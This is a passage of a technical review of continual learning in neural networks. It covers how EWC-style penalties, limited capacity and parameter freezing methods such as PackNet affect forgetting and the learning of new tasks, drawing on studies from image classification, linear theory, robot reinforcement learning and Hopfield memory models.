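3. Train a temporary linear classifier on the frozen features of those examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the new task's test images, then discard it.

Normal training on the full dataset then resumes where it left off, with whatever protection the method uses. The probe's score is a raw accuracy, whereas the scores from Continual World and CTrL subtract the result of a fresh network.

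Chen and colleagues compared plain finetuning, two methods that store some old examples and two that reuse all the old data. For pretrained networks, they added a variant of finetuning that trains the new output layer first. They calculated the rank correlation between retention and probe accuracy across all methods and repeated runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the networks ranked in the same order by how little they forgot and by how well their features suited the next task. The table gives the range of correlations over probes with 5, 10 and 20 examples per class.

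| Task sequence | Random starting weights | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of 5 classes | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Split ImageNet, 100 tasks of 10 classes | 0.79 to 0.85 | not tested |
| CLEAR10, 10 kinds of object over ten years | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| CLEAR100, 100 kinds of object over ten years | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks of 2 classes | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
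| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks that each cover the same 20 broad categories | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 |

All the correlations were positive, and most were statistically significant. Networks that forgot less generally had features that worked better on the next task, although the relationship was much weaker on some task sequences than on Split CIFAR-100.

Among the pretrained networks, the variant whose output layer was trained first had the best probe scores, although it did not forget the least on the task sequence. This apparent exception supports the argument, because the variant kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining data.

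Chen and colleagues suggest that less forgetful networks have more varied features that separate classes more clearly. They tested this with a score that rises when features differ more between classes and less within each class. With random starting weights, the score's correlation with retention was about 0.8 on CLEAR100 and Split ImageNet but only 0.3 to 0.5 on the other four sequences, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

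The correlations do not show that preventing forgetting causes the improvement. The two methods that generally produced the least forgetting trained the network on all the old data alongside the new. That extra data could have reduced forgetting and separately improved the features. Storing more examples for replay usually improved both measures, but it also gave the network more data to learn from.

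### The small test of EWC

None of the methods in those correlations penalizes parameter changes. Chen and colleagues tested EWC and a uniform L2 penalty only on Split CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, because running EWC on larger models and longer sequences was too computationally demanding. They chose each penalty's strength using held-out data.

| Method | Forgetting | Probe, 10 examples per class | Probe, 20 examples | Probe, 100 examples |
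|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 32.1 points | 71.6% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| Uniform L2 | 26.4 points | 72.7% | 76.6% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 22.0 points | 74.3% | 77.0% | 82.0% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, with EWC forgetting least and giving the best features. But its advantage over plain finetuning is only two to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. EWC still forgot 22 points, so its penalty was fairly weak. The result is therefore poor evidence about the features learned under the much stronger penalties in Continual World and CTrL.

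### How good features can lead to poor learning

A protected network can start a new task with better features than a fresh network and still finish with a worse result. In the one-parameter model, suppose the anchor is 1 away from the new task's best value and a fresh network starts 3 away. Before training, the protected network's squared error is 1 and the fresh network's is 9. With an averaged loss and a stiffness of 2, the protected network's error falls to about 0.44 after 1,000 examples, while the fresh network's error falls to 0.001 because it has no penalty.

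Few-shot probing measures the head start that a network's features give it on a new task, while the Continual World and CTrL scores measure what happens during or after restrained training. Chen and colleagues accept that methods for reducing forgetting can have negative transfer by the usual measures, but claim that the features can be better even then.

Their results show that plentiful data can make a head start irrelevant. On Split CIFAR-100 with random starting weights, forgetting ranged from 3 to 26 points across the five methods. But after training on a new task's full dataset, the networks averaged between 81.0% and 82.4% accuracy on that task with every method.

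A researcher could test more directly whether poor features or the penalty limits learning by copying the protected network, removing the penalty and finetuning the whole copy on the new task. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test with only a few examples per class. Networks that forgot less again tended to do better. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.93 on Split CIFAR-100 and about 0.5 on Split CIFAR-10, but none were statistically significant on the CIFAR-100 sequence with 20 broad categories. These results are for networks with random starting weights, and the methods tested did not include EWC.

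The more useful measure depends on how the network will be used. Feature quality matters more to someone who plans to finetune a separate copy for each new application, because they can drop the penalty. Someone who needs a single network to keep working on every task has to keep the penalty, so the result of training with it matters more.

### A case that no penalty strength can solve

The effect of restraining the weights is easiest to calculate in linear models. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) studies two linear regression tasks with noisy labels and a uniform L2 penalty. It assumes that the same weights are best for both tasks, so the tasks do not conflict and differ only in their inputs. The more a task's inputs vary in some direction, the more accurately the weight for that direction can be estimated from its data.

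Even with this shared solution, plain finetuning can forget badly. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the two tasks' inputs in one direction, and let each task have n examples. Forgetting in that direction is then

(noise variance / n) × (v₁/v₂ − 1)

If v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 1/n, forgetting is close to the full noise variance, no matter how large n is. The first task determined the weight accurately, but the second task's data contain almost no information about it, so finetuning replaces the accurate value with one fitted mostly to noise.

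A penalty can prevent forgetting, but it causes what Li and colleagues call intransigence, which is how far the error on each task exceeds the best possible error just after training on that task. In one of their examples, the second task has little data about a weight that the first task determined well, and somewhat more data about a weight that the first task could not measure. With 1,000 examples per task and a noise variance of 1, their formulas give forgetting of about 1.0 without a penalty. A well-chosen penalty reduces this to about 0.008 and adds only about 0.0025 to the error from the weight that the first task could not measure.

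In another of their examples, no penalty strength works well. The first task determines weight 1 accurately but has almost no data about weight 2, so the value that the penalty pulls weight 2 toward is mostly noise. The second task has the same small amount of data about each weight. Retention requires a strong penalty on weight 1 and learning requires a weak one on weight 2, but a uniform penalty applies the same strength to both. Let m be the penalty strength multiplied by n. When n is large and the noise variance is 1, the formulas reduce to forgetting of 1/(1 + m)² and a failure to learn of m²/(1 + m)².

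| m | Forgetting | Failure to learn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The lowest total error is 0.5, and more data does not reduce it. Joint training on both tasks would have an error of 2/n, or 0.002 with 1,000 examples per task. A single set of weights can therefore perform both tasks almost perfectly, so the obstacle is the penalty.

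Li and colleagues suspect that a penalty weighted by the old loss's curvature, as in EWC, could solve this example because it would hold weight 1 firmly and leave weight 2 almost free. Their theory covers only the uniform penalty, so it does not show how well EWC would work in general. The theory also excludes tasks that need different weights, where the conflict can only be worse.

### Full and diagonal Fisher information

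EWC's diagonal approximation can itself prevent a network from learning. In the earlier example, task A's loss, 5(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², depends only on the sum of two weights. If training on A ended at (1, 1) and task B's loss is ½(θ₁ − θ₂ − 2)², then B's loss starts at 2. Both losses are zero at (2, 0), so the ideal change raises θ₁ by 1 and lowers θ₂ by 1.

With the full Fisher matrix, the penalty for that change is zero, so training reaches (2, 0). The diagonal version gives each weight an importance of 10 and penalizes any movement. With λ = 1, each weight moves by only 1/6 and task B's loss falls from 2 to 1.39, even though moving the weights all the way would not have increased the old task's loss.

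Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analysed this difference in larger linear networks. In his model, a small set of hidden variables generates both the inputs and the correct outputs of each task. Feature similarity, ρₐ, is the correlation between two tasks' mappings from hidden variables to inputs, and readout similarity, ρ_b, is the correlation between their mappings from hidden variables to correct outputs.

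Hiratani defines transfer as the reduction in error on task 2 that comes from learning task 1, before any training on task 2. With no penalty, it is

ρₐ(2ρ_b − ρₐ)

When the two tasks are identical, this equals 1. When familiar inputs need completely new outputs (ρₐ = 1 and ρ_b = 0), it is −1, because the network confidently produces its old outputs. When unfamiliar inputs need familiar outputs (ρₐ = 0 and ρ_b = 1), it is 0. Retention is also worst with familiar inputs and new outputs. Permuted MNIST is closer to the case of unfamiliar inputs and familiar outputs, so it is a relatively harmless kind of task change.

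Hiratani found that a penalty using the full Fisher matrix gives almost perfect retention at any nonzero strength when the tasks differ in their features and the inputs have many more dimensions than the hidden variables. The penalty blocks changes only in the few directions that the old inputs occupy, leaving many others for the new task. In his solution, the network also learns the second task fully. If the features are identical, no directions remain free, and the network learns a compromise between the old outputs and the new ones.

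He also found that the full Fisher penalty did not reduce transfer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because he measured transfer before any training on task 2. If the network learned task 1 without a penalty, the penalty could not yet have affected the result. The solution for task 2 itself is better evidence that the full matrix leaves room for learning.

In the linear model, the diagonal approximation was much less robust than the full matrix; its performance depended more on the penalty strength and on how similar the tasks were. The full matrix has zero stiffness in every direction the old task did not use, while the diagonal approximation has some stiffness in nearly all of those directions.

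EWC did better in a nonlinear network. Hiratani trained a network with one hidden layer on a version of Permuted MNIST in which he could vary both kinds of similarity. The full matrix takes too much computation for such a network, so he used an approximation that includes interactions within each layer but not between layers. With this approximation, the network retained the first task well over a wide range of penalty strengths. The diagonal's performance was much closer to the approximation's than to the uniform penalty's, and slightly better than the approximation's in conditions where both did poorly. Hiratani thinks this is because only some hidden units are active for any given input, so many diagonal entries are close to zero and the penalty restricts unused directions less than the linear theory predicts. Crude importance estimates can clearly obstruct learning, but they may account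 for less of the problem in real networks than in linear ones.

### Actor, critic and exploration in robot learning

The penalties in the Continual World robot tests applied only to the actor, which chooses movements, not to the critic, which estimates how good they are. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues studied where transfer in those tests comes from in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a robot on one task and then another, for all 100 ordered pairs of the benchmark's ten tasks. In each experiment, they kept only some parts of the first task's training and reset the rest.

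| What carried over to the second task | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 |
| Exploration with the old policy | 0.09 |
| Critic | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.35 |

The critic contributed most, and the actor, the only part that EWC restrains, contributed least. The three effects were nearly independent, since they add up to the total of 0.35.

The critic helped only when it was free to change. When Wołczyk and colleagues carried over the critic but trained only its output layer, average transfer fell to −1.29, and all 100 pairs did worse than a fresh network. In the ten-task sequence, a very weak penalty on the critic made no difference to the results, and a stronger one made them worse. They attribute this to the critic learning partly from its own predictions, which means any bias from a penalty can feed back into its training.

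Exploration had a surprisingly large effect on EWC's scores, given that the random movements at the start of each task take up only 1% of the robot's training on it. Wołczyk and colleagues tried replacing these with movements generated by the actor's output layers from earlier tasks. The table shows average transfer in the ten-task sequence and in the 20-stage version that repeats it.

| Exploration at the start of each task | EWC, 10 tasks | EWC, 20 stages | PackNet, 20 stages |
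|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Policy from the previous task | 0.09 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Policy from a random earlier task | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Earlier policy that earns the most reward on the new task | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

With the best choice of exploration, EWC's transfer over 20 stages rose from −0.14 to 0.28, and its final success rate rose from 60% to 71%. The penalty still applied to the actor throughout, so much of EWC's negative transfer in this benchmark came from how the robot gathered its first experience of each task. EWC had preserved skills that the standard procedure did not use. Part of the gain probably comes from tasks that repeat within the 20 stages, because a suitable policy for them already exists.

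Behavioural cloning protects old tasks while leaving individual weights free to change. It stores some situations from each old task, along with the actor's responses, and trains the network to keep giving similar responses. In the ten-task sequence with random exploration, its transfer was 0.41, compared with 0.31 for plain finetuning and 0.03 for EWC. Its final success rate was 84%, against 63% for EWC. This suggests that restricting the weights, rather than remembering old tasks, slowed EWC's learning of new ones. However, cloning also trains on stored data from old tasks, which may improve the network's features in ways that a penalty cannot.

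Combining cloning with the best exploration method raised transfer over 20 stages to 0.54. This nearly matches the 0.55 that Wołczyk and colleagues estimated was possible with better exploration. Their estimate was 0.46 before they allowed for better exploration.

### Loss of plasticity without a penalty

A network can become worse at learning even without a penalty. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as "forward interference", in which earlier learning impairs later learning. The essay notes that two common techniques substantially reduce the problem: weight decay and layer normalisation, which keeps the activity of the units in each layer within a standard range. It also reports an argument that abrupt switches between tasks cause some of the loss, and that networks may stay more adaptable when their data change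 gradually.

Plain finetuning also learned more slowly late in the Continual World sequence, so any test of a penalty needs it as a control. If only the protected network slows down, the penalty's restraint on the weights is the more likely cause.

Very varied training may limit later learning in another way. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built Banyan, a simulated world in which an agent moves around a small grid and combines objects to make a target object. Each task has a floor plan and a recipe, and the agent has to discover the recipe. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten collections of tasks in sequence, and varied the number of floor plans and the number of recipes in each collection from 1 to 256, for up to 65,536 combinations.

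With more variety, agents coped better with each change. With the most variety, they began every new collection at about the success rate they had reached on the previous one, but they made less progress after that. With 16 floor plans and 16 recipes, the success rate at the end of training rose from about 69% on the first collection to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it was about 77% on the first, 79% on the third and 81% on the tenth.

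These figures show that the agents improved less over the sequence when there was more variety, which is not negative forward transfer in the usual sense. The agents learned the first collection from scratch, and even with the greatest variety they did slightly better on the tenth. Some of the shortfall may reflect the difficulty of learning 65,536 combinations in the time available, because more variety also makes each collection harder. But difficulty does not explain all of it, since by the end the same agents succeeded on 93% of tasks from the first collection, without having trained on it again.

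Seth and colleagues tested replay, separate output layers for each collection, and continual backpropagation, which counters loss of plasticity by replacing hidden units that contribute little. None of these restored steady improvement at the highest level of variety, and neither did larger networks or a different memory architecture. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a simulation of two-dimensional physics puzzles. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agents keep refining what all the collections have in common, at the expense of what is specific to the newest one. They think this may happen because the features an agent learns first go on shaping everything it learns later. They did not test EWC, SI or any other penalty that pulls parameters towards an anchor.

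## Capacity: whether a single network must saturate or grow

A protected network may also learn a new task badly because it has no room left. A simple argument suggests that any network of fixed size must eventually reach this point:

1. A network with a finite number of parameters can store only a finite amount of information.
2. Each new task needs some information that the earlier tasks did not supply.
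3. New tasks keep coming.
4. The network may not forget any of them.

If all four premises are true, the network must at some point stop learning or grow. Veniat and colleagues make a similar claim about penalty methods, which they expect to "inevitably either forget or stop learning" as task sequences become longer and more diverse. They attribute this to both the methods' rigidity and the network's fixed capacity. They make the claim in their review of earlier research, not as a result of their own, and cite van de Ven and Tolias, who compared methods on short sequences of digit tasks. Support for the claim therefore comes mostly from the argument itself.

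### How much room new tasks need

The premise that a network has finite storage is true. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can hold at most 32 million bits, and in practice it holds far less.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved a related limit on the learning process. They used the PAC framework, in which a learner must use random examples to find, with high probability, a rule that makes few errors. Any learner that goes through a sequence of tasks once needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. EWC with a single penalty stores the same number of values however many tasks it has seen, so no penalty strength could make it succeed on every long sequence.

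Lower bounds of this kind describe the hardest sequences of tasks, and sequences of related tasks may need much less memory. Chen and her coauthors also found an algorithm whose memory requirement scales well if it can pass over the tasks repeatedly, and the number of passes grows only logarithmically. This suggests that a compact solution to all the tasks can exist even when a learner that sees each task only once cannot find it.

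The argument that a single network must saturate or grow works only if the new information from successive tasks eventually adds up to more than any fixed limit. It is not enough for every task to add something. Suppose the first task needs 100 units of information and each later task needs half as much new information as the one before. The total never reaches 200, so a network with room for 200 units could go on learning forever.

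New tasks can need little extra capacity when they share structure with earlier ones. For example, a network that already recognises many kinds of object needs little more than new labels to group them differently. Veniat and colleagues want a method's memory to grow more slowly than the number of tasks when the tasks are related. Exact repeats need no extra capacity, yet EWC's transfer still fell when the Continual World benchmark repeated the same ten robot tasks.

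Even when the total grows without limit, the argument does not establish when the network will fill up. Suppose a network has room for 32 million bits, the structure common to all tasks takes up 20 million, and each task adds 1,000 of its own. The network can learn 12,000 tasks before it is full, which may be more than it will ever be trained on.

### Evidence that tasks share weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how far two tasks rely on the same weights by comparing their Fisher information. They scaled each task's importances to add up to 1, then calculated an overlap between 0, for tasks that depend on entirely different weights, and 1, for tasks with the same relative importances. For the diagonal importances that EWC uses, the formula reduces to

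overlap = Σᵢ √(fᵢ gᵢ)

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the scaled importances of weight i for the two tasks. If one task has importances of 10 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 10, the overlap is about 0.2.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" reports an experiment with a network of six hidden layers of 100 units, trained on two versions of Permuted MNIST. One version shuffled only an 8-by-8 square of pixels in the middle of the image, so the tasks remained similar. The other shuffled a 26-by-26 square, which covers almost the whole image. The similar tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. The dissimilar tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers and shared weights mainly near the output.

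This high overlap is evidence against the idea that every task needs its own part of the network. However, it shows only that both tasks are sensitive to the same weights, and they could still need different values for those weights. The measurement also compares only two tasks at a time, so it does not show how the total capacity needed grows over a long sequence of tasks.

### Stiff networks and full networks

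A network can become unable to learn long before it is full, because EWC and SI add new importance to each weight after every task. Suppose that each task's loss is a parabola in a single weight, with a curvature of 1 and its own best value. After k tasks, EWC with λ = 1 holds the weight to its anchor, a, with a stiffness of k. If the next task's best value is b, training minimises

½(θ − b)² + (k/2)(θ − a)²

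and the weight covers 1/(k + 1) of the distance from a to b. The table compares this with online EWC, the version by Schwarz and colleagues in which old importance fades, using a fading factor of γ = 0.9.

| Earlier tasks | Stiffness, EWC | Distance covered, EWC | Stiffness, online EWC | Distance covered, online EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 10 | 10 | 1/11 | 5.9 | 15% |
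| 100 | 100 | 1/101 | 9.0 | 10% |

With ordinary EWC, the weight eventually hardly moves, whereas with online EWC the stiffness levels off, so the weight always covers at least a tenth of the distance.

For losses that are exactly quadratic, the shrinking steps are correct because they keep the weight at the average of all the tasks' best values, which is also where joint training would put it. If the best value is 0 for a hundred old tasks and 1 for a new one, the total loss is lowest at 1/101. The new task does badly because it conflicts with the hundred others, and a network with one weight cannot fit them all.

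In a real network, the loss is not quadratic, and there may be a much better solution far from the anchor. Suppose that each of the hundred earlier tasks has the loss θ²(θ − 3)²/18. This loss is zero at both θ = 0, where the earlier training ended, and θ = 3, and its curvature at θ = 0 is 1. Let the new task's loss be ½(θ − 3)². Setting θ = 3 would reduce the loss on all 101 tasks to zero. EWC uses only the curvature at 0, so it moves the weight to about 0.03 and leaves the new task with a loss of 4.4, barely below the 4.5 it started with. The network has enough capacity for every task, but the penalty keeps it from reaching the solution they share.

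Each task increases the penalty only on changes to the weights it depends on. Tasks that use separate weights spread the penalty through the network, while tasks that share weights concentrate it in those weights and leave the rest free to change. Sharing therefore leaves more capacity for later tasks, but it makes the shared features harder to change when a later task needs a different version of them.

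### Using joint training to tell them apart

Joint training can show whether a protected network failed to learn a task because the penalty restricted its weights too much or because it lacked capacity. If a fresh network of the same size learns all the tasks together, including the failed one, lack of capacity was not the cause. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, use this reasoning to attribute forgetting on Split MNIST to the learning algorithm.

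Joint training succeeds on Split MNIST when the network must infer the task, so a lack of capacity does not explain EWC's poor results there.

If joint training fails, the next step is to repeat it with a larger network. Success would suggest that the original network was too small. If the larger network also fails, the problem may be the training procedure, or the tasks may contradict each other, as when the same image requires different answers in different tasks and the input doesn't identify the task.

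Joint training tests whether one set of weights can perform all the tasks, but not whether a learner could find those weights without the old data. The proof by Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng suggests that these can be very different questions. In the example with two solutions, even joint training could fail if it started near θ = 0, because the combined loss rises steeply between there and θ = 3. Repeating joint training from several random starting points makes the test more reliable.

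A larger network may also do better for reasons other than extra room, so if it forgets less, the smaller one was not necessarily full. Some networks change their internal features a great deal when they learn a task, while "lazy" networks keep their features close to where they started. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) found that widening a network's layers helped continual learning only when it made the network lazier.

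### The Hopfield network and its sudden collapse

Theoretical models of memory show what can happen when a network really does fill up. The best known is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns such as small black-and-white images in the connections between its units. Each of its n units has a value of +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. To store p patterns, the network sets the weight between units i and j to

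Wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern and the sum runs over all the stored patterns. Two units that usually have the same value get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and updates one unit at a time, setting each to the sign of its weighted input. If the damage is not too severe, the units settle into the original pattern.

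For random patterns, Zenke and Laborieux give a limit of about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for a network of 1,000 units. In what physicists call the blackout catastrophe, a network that exceeds this limit cannot recall any of its patterns, including those it recalled perfectly before.

The collapse is sudden because all the patterns have equal strength in the weights and interfere with each other equally, so they all fail together. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, each unit receives the correct signal with a strength of 1, plus interference from the other patterns, typically of size √(p/n). At the limit, this interference is about 0.37, enough to flip roughly four units in a thousand. Those wrong units then disturb others, and just beyond the limit the errors multiply until the pattern is lost.

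These figures also give an estimate of storage per weight. A network of 1,000 units has about 500,000 distinct weights, and 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each come to 138,000 bits. That is about 0.28 bits per weight, far below the 32 bits a computer typically uses to store one. The estimate applies only to this storage rule and to random patterns, so it does not indicate how much a deep network can learn.

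Some researchers call the blackout "catastrophic forgetting", which can be confusing because, as Zenke and Laborieux point out, the two problems are almost opposites. New learning overwrites old memories too easily in an ordinary deep network, whereas in a Hopfield network overwriting prevents the blackout by keeping the number of stored memories below the limit.

### The same collapse under EWC

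In the journal version of the EWC paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues analyzed the capacity of a linear network with 1,000 weights that learns, one at a time, to associate random patterns with one of two outputs. They counted a pattern as retained while its signal was stronger than the interference from all the other patterns.

In this model, the total Fisher information grows in proportion to the number of patterns, so EWC changes the weights less with each new pattern, as in the example with a single weight. After t patterns, each contributes 1/t of the weights. With n weights, the ratio of signal to interference is √(n/t), the same for every pattern. For a network with 1,000 weights, the ratio is 2 after 250 patterns and 1 after 1,000.

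Under plain gradient descent, the signal of an old pattern starts to fade exponentially as the number of patterns approaches the number of weights, while recent patterns stay strong. EWC therefore retains more patterns near this limit, but beyond it EWC does worse than plain gradient descent. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that EWC is then prone to the same blackout as the Hopfield network, in which it can neither retrieve old patterns nor store new ones.

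The table uses the same arithmetic to compare equal shares with gradual forgetting, in which every stored pattern weakens by 1% whenever a new one arrives.

| Patterns seen | Retained with equal shares | Retained with 1% fading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 149 |
| 900 | 900 | 149 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 149 |

If old patterns faded at the best constant rate, about 0.14% per new pattern, the network would always retain its latest 368 patterns. Equal shares are therefore much better for a network that will never reach its limit, but useless for one that will go far beyond it.

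Rahman, Bose and Chakrabartty (2022), in *On-device Synaptic Memory Consolidation using Fowler-Nordheim Quantum-tunneling*, found the same collapse in a model of an electronic device. Each synapse, or connection, becomes harder to change the more the network uses it, much as weights do under EWC. The researchers presented 2,000 random patterns to a simulated network of 1,000 synapses. At around 1,000 patterns, the network lost everything it had stored and could not form new memories. When they adjusted the synapses to forget gradually, the share of patterns retained declined slowly, but capacity no longer grew in proportion to the number of synapses. The device follows the same formula as Kirkpatrick and colleagues' linear network, so the result demonstrates that analysis more than it provides independent evidence about deep networks.

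Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw no blackout in their digit and Atari experiments, and thought this was probably because the networks were well below capacity. They did not lengthen the task sequences until the networks failed, so this explanation is untested.

Random patterns are also the worst case for any memory. They have nothing in common, so each one needs as much new capacity as the last, and all the premises of the capacity argument hold by design. Real tasks usually share structure, which should delay the collapse and might prevent it.

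### Making room by forgetting

Under the capacity argument, a network must eventually stop learning or grow only because it is not allowed to forget. If it can lose old tasks gradually, it can keep learning indefinitely at a fixed size, as in online EWC. With γ = 0.9 in the one-weight example, a task's influence on the weight falls to about 35% of its original level after ten more tasks and to 0.5% after fifty.

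Whether older tasks can be allowed to fade depends on the application. A recommendation system may have little use for what its users liked ten years ago, while a medical system may need to recognise a disease it last saw at the start of training. Fading by age also ignores how useful a task still is, so the network can lose old skills that still matter while keeping recent ones of little use.

Simple gradual forgetting can be very wasteful, as researchers discovered in the early 1990s when they tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip (Fusi, 2021, *Memory capacity of neural network models*). The chip's synapses could store their strengths only with limited precision, and new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. Models from the 1980s had suggested that capacity would grow in proportion to the size of the network.

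Zenke and Laborieux give a formula for the simplest case, in which each synapse is either weak or strong and each new memory flips it with probability q. With N synapses and r new memories per unit of time, a memory lasts for a time proportional to

ln(q√N) / (qr)

A memory's lifetime grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses, so adding synapses hardly helps. If q = 1, increasing their number from a million to 100 million makes a memory last only a third longer. Reducing q makes a memory last longer but weakens it from the start.

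Fusi, Drew and Abbott's 2005 cascade model gives each synapse hidden states as well as a strength. Repeated strengthening pushes a strong synapse into deeper states, where it becomes less and less likely to change. Some synapses can then learn quickly while others preserve older memories. A memory's strength falls roughly as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decay. In 2016, Benna and Fusi replaced the separate states with a chain of linked quantities, like beakers of water joined by pipes. In their model, a memory's strength relative to interference from other memories falls only as 1/√t, and capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

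EWC weights also become harder to change with use, but never become easier to change again. The cascade model allows both, so it can keep learning indefinitely. However, Zenke and Laborieux report that attempts to use it in deep networks have had limited success. They suggest that deep learning may violate the model's assumptions, because weight increases and decreases do not balance out and the memories are correlated.

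### A claimed proof that capacity must run out

Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, present a theorem that seems to settle the question. They conclude that even if each task differs only slightly from the last, the network's capacity eventually diverges and makes the model unusable, whatever its architecture or training method.

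Their definition of capacity is unusual because it is based on the lowest loss the network can achieve, so a higher value means worse performance. For each task, they find the minimum achievable weighted sum of the losses on all tasks so far, then take the highest of these minimums up to that point. The capacity is the sum of these maximums over the current task and all the remaining ones. The theorem concerns how this sum grows with the number of tasks.

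A sum like this can grow without limit even if the network never gets any worse, so its divergence does not by itself show that the network has saturated. If the value were 0.01 after every task, the sum would be 1 after 100 tasks and 100 after 10,000.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. Chakraborty and Raghavan assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights stays above a fixed positive value at the optimum, whereas at an ordinary minimum it is zero. They also assume that the change between tasks and its effect on the loss never fall below fixed positive values. This resembles the premise that every task brings something new, but a task can differ from the previous one without adding new information. A sequence that alternates between the same two tasks changes by the same amount each time, yet a network that has learned both has nothing more to store.

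The proof contains a sign error. Chakraborty and Raghavan derive an upper limit on the change in capacity from one task to the next, then multiply both sides by −1 to get a lower limit. This should make the limit negative, but they keep it positive. For example, x ≤ 5 implies −x ≥ −5, not −x ≥ 5. With the correct sign, the result is compatible with no deterioration, and the later theorems about divergence depend on this result.

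In their experiments, performance did get worse over some task sequences. In one experiment, a small network learned 20 sine waves whose height and frequency increased from task to task. The loss rose more when the steps between tasks were larger, and adding a uniform L2 penalty to replay slowed the increase. None of the experiments used EWC or SI.

The largest experiment trained language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters on Wikipedia, code, scientific papers and books, in that order. Chakraborty and Raghavan measured the loss on general web text after each stage. Without replay, the smaller model's loss fell after the code, but rose after the papers and again after the books. The larger model's loss also rose as new tasks arrived, but stayed lower than the smaller model's. Four tasks are too few to show whether the loss would keep rising, and loss on web text only indirectly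 measures what the models remembered about each task.

Chakraborty and Raghavan also trained models of the same sizes on all four collections together, for the same total number of steps. These models had a lower loss on the web text than those trained in sequence, with or without replay. The order of training, not their size, therefore limited the models trained in sequence.

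## Freezing and adding parameters instead of penalising change

EWC penalises changes to important parameters but does not prevent them. Other methods freeze the parameters that an old task uses and train only spare or newly added ones on the next task. If the network keeps using exactly the same parameters for the old task, its outputs on that task cannot change, so later training causes no forgetting. These methods need no importance estimates or penalty strength, but they usually need the task's identity to select the right parameters. Whether new tasks become easier to learn depends on how they can use the frozen features.

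### Dividing one network among the tasks

PackNet fits all the tasks into a network of fixed size. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, started with VGG-16, a large image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and made room for new tasks as follows:

1. Prune the network by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero, typically 50% or 75% of them.
2. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
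3. Train the pruned weights on the next task, starting from zero. The frozen weights still contribute to the network's output but do not change.
4. Prune the new task's own weights, retrain those that remain and freeze them. The weights this frees are available for the following task.

A stored mask records which task first used each weight. To perform the second task, for example, the network uses the weights from the first two tasks and switches off all later ones. Old tasks therefore lose accuracy only once, when their weights are pruned. Removing 75% of VGG-16's weights raised its ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9%, and later tasks did not change it.

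Mallya and Lazebnik then added three tasks: recognising bird species, car models and flower types. The table gives error rates, with PackNet's averaged over all six orders of the new tasks.

| Task | New output layer only | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate finetuned networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 39.2% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
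| Cars | 56.4% | 23.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 8.7% |

PackNet came within 2.4 percentage points of the separate networks on every new task. It needed 595 MB of storage, against 2,173 MB for four separate networks, and training took about one and a half times as long as plain finetuning. The separate networks also started from ImageNet features, so the table shows that freezing weights did little harm to performance, but it does not measure transfer against a network trained from scratch.

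The new tasks needed few weights of their own. When Mallya and Lazebnik pruned 90% of the weights trained on cars, leaving about 5% of the network's weights for that task, the error on cars rose only from 15.8% to 17.8%.

Even so, each new task leaves fewer free weights for the next. VGG-16 had about 67 million free weights after the first pruning. With 75% pruning after each new task, the first new task keeps about 17 million weights, the third about 9 million and the tenth would keep only 1.3 million. As the free weights run out, PackNet still retains its old tasks perfectly but learns new ones less well. The error on cars was 16.0% when that task was added first, 18.3% when it was second and 19.9% when it was third. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend starting with the hardest or least related task if the order is known.

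Giving every task an equal share of the weights would avoid this decline, but it requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. Wołczyk and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation of PackNet, which matched finetuning's forward transfer without forgetting in their robot benchmark. PackNet also gives a repeated task a new share of weights, even though the network can already perform it.

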